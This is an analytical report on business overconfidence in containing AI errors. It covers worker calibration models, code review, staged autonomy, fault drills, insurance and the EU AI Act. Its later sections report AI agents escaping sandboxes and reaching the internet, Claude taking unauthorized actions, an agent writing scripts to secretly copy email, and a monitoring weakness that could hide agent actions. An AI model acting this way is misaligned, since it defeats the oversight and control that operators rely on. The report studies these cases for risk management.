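When the AI's true success rate rises from 16% to 29%, the overconfident worker's results get worse. He now believes the AI succeeds half the time, so he stops checking and starts 100 projects, of which 29 succeed. He would have done better without AI. If he had known the true rate, he would have spent about 37 minutes checking each of 62 projects, and 38 would have succeeded. Once the true rate reaches 50%, skipping the check is the best choice in this example, so his overconfidence no longer does harm.

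Qi and Wang prove that results can fall in this way only over part of the range, and show that they do fall whenever the overestimate is large enough. A small overestimate does little damage in their model. A worker who believes that the AI succeeds 50% of the time when the true rate is 45% loses less than 2% of his successes. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a five-point mistake can reduce a worker's value to the employer by a third. The models differ because Qi and Wang's worker gradually shortens his checks, while Huang and colleagues' worker abruptly changes how he works. A company that wants to estimate the harm from slight overconfidence therefore needs to know whether its own staff adjust gradually or abruptly.

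When workers are overconfident in the AI, the firm's profit falls faster than the number of successes, because they start more projects and the firm pays for the AI on each one. If workers underrate the AI, better AI still improves results, but more slowly. Mild skepticism can even raise profit, because workers don't pay for the AI and would otherwise check less than the firm would like. The model values a failed project at zero, but a wrong refund loses money, so overconfidence would do more harm in that case.

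Companies can reduce the problem by telling staff how often the AI is right on their own tasks. Qi and Wang cite reports that some companies do nearly the opposite and judge employees partly by how much they use AI.

### The bottleneck of human review

Software development shows most clearly what happens to checking when output rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared version.

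The company roughly reached its goal in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they continued to use it. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The additional pull requests were also larger than before, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces.

Human review didn't keep up. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and within months of the announcement automated tools were reviewing more of them than people did. People also increasingly approved changes without comment. Even so, developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat.

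This is the best evidence for the optimists. Output roughly doubled, software took over much of the checking from people, and measured quality held steady. But with twice as many changes, a flat reversal rate still means twice as many reversals per engineer. Developers also reverse a change only when somebody notices a fault, and some faults in the newer changes may not have appeared by April 2026. The company encouraged AI use and set no spending limits, so He and colleagues regard its gain as an upper bound.

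Studies of open-source software differ on how much review pull requests made with AI receive. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI had received no outside review or comment. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that people merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones on average, but that those from four of the five agents drew more comments, so faster merging doesn't always mean less scrutiny.

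Value also may not rise in proportion to the amount of code. He and colleagues caution that the number of pull requests is only a proxy for productivity. A company that measures its gains by how much code it produces may overstate them, because customers benefit only from the software it releases.

### What companies report gaining

Company-wide gains from AI are modest so far. In PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026), 56% of chief executives say AI has neither raised revenue nor lowered costs, and only about a quarter have seen lower costs. PwC suggests that weak risk management may be one reason, because companies without a formal approach to it keep to small, isolated projects. Only 51% have such an approach. If PwC is right, some oversight pays for itself by letting companies use AI more widely. However, PwC sells advice on managing AI risk, and these figures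 don't show whether companies with a formal approach earned more.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. In the survey, 37% of respondents say AI has contributed to their organization's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same share as a year earlier, although the share of large organizations using agents at scale rose from 27% to 40%. Far more respondents (80%) say AI has made them personally more productive, but people often misjudge such gains. One in five respondents also says the cost of operating AI has limited its use.

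With a 5% sample, the refund agent cuts costs by about 94%, which is unusually large. In the McKinsey survey, 38% of respondents whose organizations use AI in service operations report lower costs there, and most of them put the reduction at 10% or less. If AI saved only 10% of the $2,500 an hour that refunds cost by hand, the company would gain $250 an hour. Full review at $750 would turn that gain into a loss of $500, while reviewing a 5% sample would use up only 15% of the gain. Most companies' savings are probably too small to pay for a person to check everything.

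A survey by Tinkoff and colleagues suggests that large gains and careful oversight can go together. They call 6% of respondents high performers because these respondents attribute at least 5% of earnings to AI and describe its value as significant. High performers are more likely than others to say that their organization has decided when a person must check the AI's output and that it works to prevent unauthorized actions. But the group has only 92 members, their organizations also spend more on AI, and the survey doesn't measure how quickly they catch errors.

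The survey also partly tests the objection that savings come from removing the people who notice errors. Only 14% of respondents at organizations that use AI say it contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, whereas 32% had expected this a year earlier. Two-thirds report little or no change. Most companies therefore still have the people whose everyday work exposes mistakes, which may be one reason their savings are small. For the coming year, 39% expect AI to reduce their workforce. Companies that make those cuts will gain the savings but lose the checking those employees did in their everyday work, so their earlier record of containing errors won't show how well they can do it with fewer staff.

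## When the confidence is justified and how to test it

Some companies are right to expect that they can contain AI errors quickly. Whether a company is right depends on what it lets the system do, and it can test much of that in advance.

### The case for the confident company

Most AI errors do little damage. In the Paligo survey, at least four in five of the business leaders who saw a material error every month reported no direct financial loss or effect on revenue over the year. A company can reasonably expect its next error to be small, but it can't reasonably expect its total losses to be small, because one $2 million disclosure costs as much as 50,000 wrong refunds of $40.

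Many companies also keep agents away from their riskiest work, and only 6% fully trust them with core processes. *Your trusted advocate or your rebellious Frankenstein* (Sonnenfeld, Henriques and colleagues, 2026) finds the most consistent returns outside that work anyway, in background tasks that customers never see, such as routing trucks or restocking shelves, because staff can usually correct a mistake before a customer notices. The freight company C.H. Robinson uses 30 agents that handle over 318,000 tracking updates a month. It moves about a third more freight than in 2019 with about a third fewer employees.

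That doubles the freight per employee, although other changes since 2019 must have contributed. Most of the examples are successes that companies chose to report. Errors in background work can also go unnoticed. Sonnenfeld and colleagues calculate that an error rate of 0.5% in a system of that size would affect about 1,600 shipments a month.

Software teams commonly keep errors small by releasing a change to a few users first, watching what happens and reversing it if it causes trouble. Suppose a company gives a new version of the hypothetical refund agent only 1% of cases, or six an hour, and a reviewer checks all six in 12 minutes. If the reviewer recognizes one wrong refund in three, the company will have paid an average of three wrong refunds, totaling $120, by the time one is caught. If the new version handled every case and the reviewer checked a 5% sample, the average would be 60 wrong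 refunds, totaling $2,400.

A small release takes longer to reveal a fault. Catching the first error takes about ten hours on average if the fault affects 5% of cases, and about four days if it affects 0.5%. One afternoon without a caught error is therefore little evidence that the release is safe to widen. Some faults also appear only at full volume.

The best evidence that such methods work when developers use AI heavily comes from He and colleagues, who found that developers doubled their output without reversing a larger share of changes. But that share measures how often changes go wrong, not how long recovery takes.

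Delaying the launch also costs money. With a 5% sample, the refund agent saves about $2,360 an hour, or $1.7 million a month. The fault that ran for three weeks cost $605,400, or about 11 days of savings, so postponing the launch by a month to prevent one such fault would lose money. If AI cut the cost of refunds by only 10%, which is closer to what companies report, the saving after sampling would be about $155,000 a month, and a month's delay to prevent the same fault would be worth it. The argument against waiting is therefore much stronger for companies with unusually large gains.

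### Four conditions for quick containment

A company can reasonably expect to contain errors quickly if they show up soon after they occur, the system's actions are reversible and limited in volume, and staff have tested stopping the system. The table applies these conditions to three common uses.

| Condition | Drafting internal text | Issuing refunds | Changing production systems |
|---|---|---|---|
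| Errors show fast | Only if the reader knows the subject | Customers refused a refund complain, but overpaid ones don't | Outages show within minutes, but damaged data may not |
| Actions are reversible | Yes, until someone acts on the text or sends it out | The company can still pay a refused refund, but may not recover a wrong payment | Code yes, deleted data only from a separate backup |
| Volume is capped | People can read only so much | Yes, with limits on amounts and totals | Yes for gradual releases, but a single command can do all the damage |
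| Staff have tried the stop | Hardly necessary, because people can write the text themselves | Needs a drill that includes queued payments and replacement staff | Needs a drill that includes nights and weekends |

Confidence in AI is easiest to justify for internal drafts. They may contain many errors, but an error does no harm until someone relies on it. Confidence is no longer justified when a draft goes to a client or regulator without an expert reading it first, as Deloitte's report for the Australian government shows.

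Sonnenfeld and colleagues say companies should wait before letting AI settle billing disputes alone, because such decisions are close to the customer and hard to undo. That seems right for a disputed hospital bill, but it is too strict for a $40 refund, because a company can limit the amount, check a sample of the payments and apologize to a customer it wrongly refused. The company shouldn't expect to notice every fault within hours, but it can estimate how much an unnoticed one would cost.

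In production systems, whether confidence is justified depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that changes code through gradual releases meets all four conditions if the team has practiced reversing a release. As PocketOS discovered, those conditions aren't reliably met when an agent can delete data. A company can let the first agent work with little supervision and remove the second agent's permission to delete, even if both use the same model.

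### Giving an agent more freedom in stages

Under staged autonomy, a company gives a system more freedom only when its record at the previous stage justifies it. The refund agent might begin by recommending refunds, then pay those that a person approves, then pay up to $50 without approval, and later up to $500. It should return to an earlier stage if its record worsens, or if the company changes the model or the refund policy.

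Each promotion needs enough checks to show that serious errors are rare. If staff check n cases and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that fewer than one case in 1,000 is seriously wrong, they need about 3,000 checks with no serious errors found, assuming they would recognize every one. If they recognize only one in three, they need about 9,000 checks, which cost $11,250 at $1.25 each. The agent produces that many cases in 15 hours, so most of the wait is for human review.

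Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, replaces these steps with a sliding scale. His rule blends the AI's recommendation with one from a reference process that the company has already validated:

**decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation**

The weight α lies between zero and one. If the AI recommends $100 in compensation, the company's established formula gives $40 and α is 0.25, the customer gets $55. The company resets α as evidence arrives, choosing the value with the best expected results now and later. It subtracts penalties for operational risk, for departing from the reference and for the cost of intervening. Another penalty grows with α and with a measure that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

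**Belief-at-Risk = uncertainty × (1 + recent change in beliefs) × expected loss**

Uncertainty here is the entropy of the company's beliefs, scaled to lie between zero and one. The change in beliefs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Suppose a company has steadily believed there is a 10% chance that its refund agent has a fault costing $1,200 an hour. Uncertainty is 0.47 and the expected loss is $120, so Belief-at-Risk is about 56. Then a bad batch of refunds raises its estimate to 50%. Uncertainty rises to 1, the change in beliefs is 0.51 and the expected loss is $600, so Belief-at-Risk rises to about 906 and the agent loses authority before anyone has proved that it is faulty.

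If the company becomes 99% sure of the fault and its belief settles there, uncertainty drops to 0.08 and Belief-at-Risk falls to about 96, even though the agent is almost certainly losing money. Only the rule's other terms, such as the expected results, can then keep the agent's authority low.

Dixon proves that changing only the AI's stated confidence leaves the best α unchanged. This is true by construction, because none of the benefits or penalties depends on stated confidence, so his simulation of the same point could hardly have come out differently. Excluding it still makes sense, because an agent can report 99% confidence without justification, and Rabanser and colleagues found that for most models, stated confidence did not help identify wrong answers. If a company checks an agent's confidence against outcomes and finds that it predicts them, that finding can count as part of the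 agent's record.

Dixon tested the rule on simulated investments. When the AI was excellent, the rule earned 6.1% a year, 2.8 percentage points less than the 8.9% from following the AI completely. When the AI was fragile and failed, the rule earned 5.6% a year, 8.1 points more than following the AI completely, which lost 2.5%. Judged only by average growth, the rule does better than following the AI completely if the chance of the bad case is above about 26%. But the reference process alone earned 5.3% in the bad case, so nearly all of the rule's benefit there came from not trusting the AI.

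The evidence is one author's simulation and a test on past market data, and it doesn't show that the rule would work for refunds or software. Blending also makes sense only for quantities, not for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to delete a database. For those, a company could instead let α set the share of cases that the agent decides alone.

### Testing a company's forecasts with planted faults

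A company can test how well calibrated its confidence is by having its team predict how long it will take to notice and stop various faults. Someone outside the team then plants harmless versions of those faults, such as wrong refunds to the company's own test accounts, without warning and records the actual times. The person running the drill needs a way to end it at once if it starts to affect real customers.

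In this invented run of eight drills, the team gave ranges it was 80% sure would contain the result. If nobody noticed a fault within 14 days, the organizer revealed it and timed only how long the stop took.

| Planted fault | Forecast time to notice | Actual time to notice | Forecast time to stop | Actual time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stops answering | 1–10 minutes | 3 minutes | 10–30 minutes | 20 minutes |
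| Refund larger than the purchase | 5–30 minutes | 8 minutes | 10–30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Burst of double payments | 10–60 minutes | 45 minutes | 10–30 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Same burst on a Friday night | 10–60 minutes | 3 hours | 10–30 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Refunds to closed accounts | 1–8 hours | 5 hours | 10–30 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Outdated refund policy | 2–24 hours | 9 days | 10–30 minutes | 22 minutes |
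| Right amount, wrong customer | 2–24 hours | Over 14 days | 10–30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Refunds slightly too high | 4–48 hours | Over 14 days | 10–30 minutes | 40 minutes |

The time to notice fell within the forecast range in four of the eight drills. A well-calibrated team would typically get six or seven, but it would get four or fewer about 6% of the time, so eight drills suggest overconfidence without proving it. If half the results still fell outside the ranges after 20 drills, the evidence would be stronger, because a well-calibrated team would do that badly only about 0.3% of the time. The time to stop fell within the range in five of the eight drills, and a well-calibrated team would get five or fewer about one time in five.

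The team forecast well for obvious faults during working hours but was far too optimistic about the three quiet faults and about Friday night. For a quiet fault that costs $1,200 an hour, the team's most pessimistic forecast of 48 hours implies a loss of $57,600, while 14 days would cost over $400,000. The company could automatically check that each payment goes to the customer who made the purchase, pay someone to be on call at weekends, or lower the agent's limits until one of these is in place.

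A drill can test only the faults that people think to plant, and a team that expects drills may watch more closely than usual. A good result therefore shows only that the company can handle the planted faults, and it goes out of date when the staff or the system changes.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic revised their confidence

OpenAI has published something close to such a forecast, and an unplanned test of it followed. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face attack, sets two targets. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

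On September 20, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline gained limited internet access. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic stop failed, and staff were unsure whether the run should have ended. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

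If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, stopping took about five times as long as planned. One incident can't show how well calibrated OpenAI is, but it shows why a company should time both steps. OpenAI's safety case had wrongly assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, but it was right that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model gets rewards for good results) for two weeks that summer on its latest models intended for release, and strengthened its controls. The stronger controls were not enough, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. After the September incident, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

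During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and, in some tests, reached the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws, improved its shutdown systems and resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

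Anthropic also changed course by pausing some training, which it had previously said it wouldn't need to do if people followed its safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). It also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a new check that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the check finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

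Such a check removes the need to notice and stop an error in time, but only for behavior it recognizes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models themselves, including their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, so better barriers address only part of the cause. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic now also expects outside testers to have the model look for flaws in the test environment, under close supervision, before the real test begins.

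Closer investigation has turned up many more incidents. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an internal process the company created for reporting problems. OpenAI also now publishes some near misses. *‘Significant loss of control’* (Hindustan Times) reports one that OpenAI disclosed in November, a few weeks after it happened. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them.

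OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored systems. If a similar monitor added 20% to the refund agent's $100 an hour, it would cost $20 an hour, less than paying someone to review a 5% sample. But OpenAI uses its monitors to detect theft, sabotage and unauthorized access, which are easier to spot than a refund to the wrong person.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both told Axios that safety could slow their releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The pauses are better evidence than these statements that the companies changed their minds, because the pauses delayed work that both were competing to finish. Most businesses run less capable agents with more safeguards, so they face less danger of this kind. But they also have far fewer people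 who could discover that their controls don't work.

### Evaluators, insurers and the law

A company can also ask outsiders to test its confidence. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system from the inside. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They assessed the system as it stood on or before July 21, so the finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's later tests.

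CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages from the evaluators, who agreed to publish only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. A customer who relies on an outside review of a supplier should therefore ask what the reviewers could see, what they could publish and whether they retested the fixes.

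OpenAI has since promised "deep access" to METR and three other evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California has sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

Some insurers, which judge AI risk from outside the company and with their own money at stake, have become wary. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability cover by using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. A company that counts on insurance to pay for the errors it can't contain needs to check its policy at each renewal.

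Insurers may refuse to cover a well-run AI refund agent for reasons that have nothing to do with that agent, so an exclusion doesn't prove that a system is dangerous. They can absorb one customer's loss, but a fault in a widely used model could hit thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers also have little claims history to use in setting a price.

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this preparation, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and interrupt them safely. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to competent, trained people, monitor how the systems operate and keep their logs for at least six months. If a company has reason to think a system presents a serious risk, it must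 suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Where the duties do apply, the law requires that someone be able to stop the system, but it sets no time limit for doing so.
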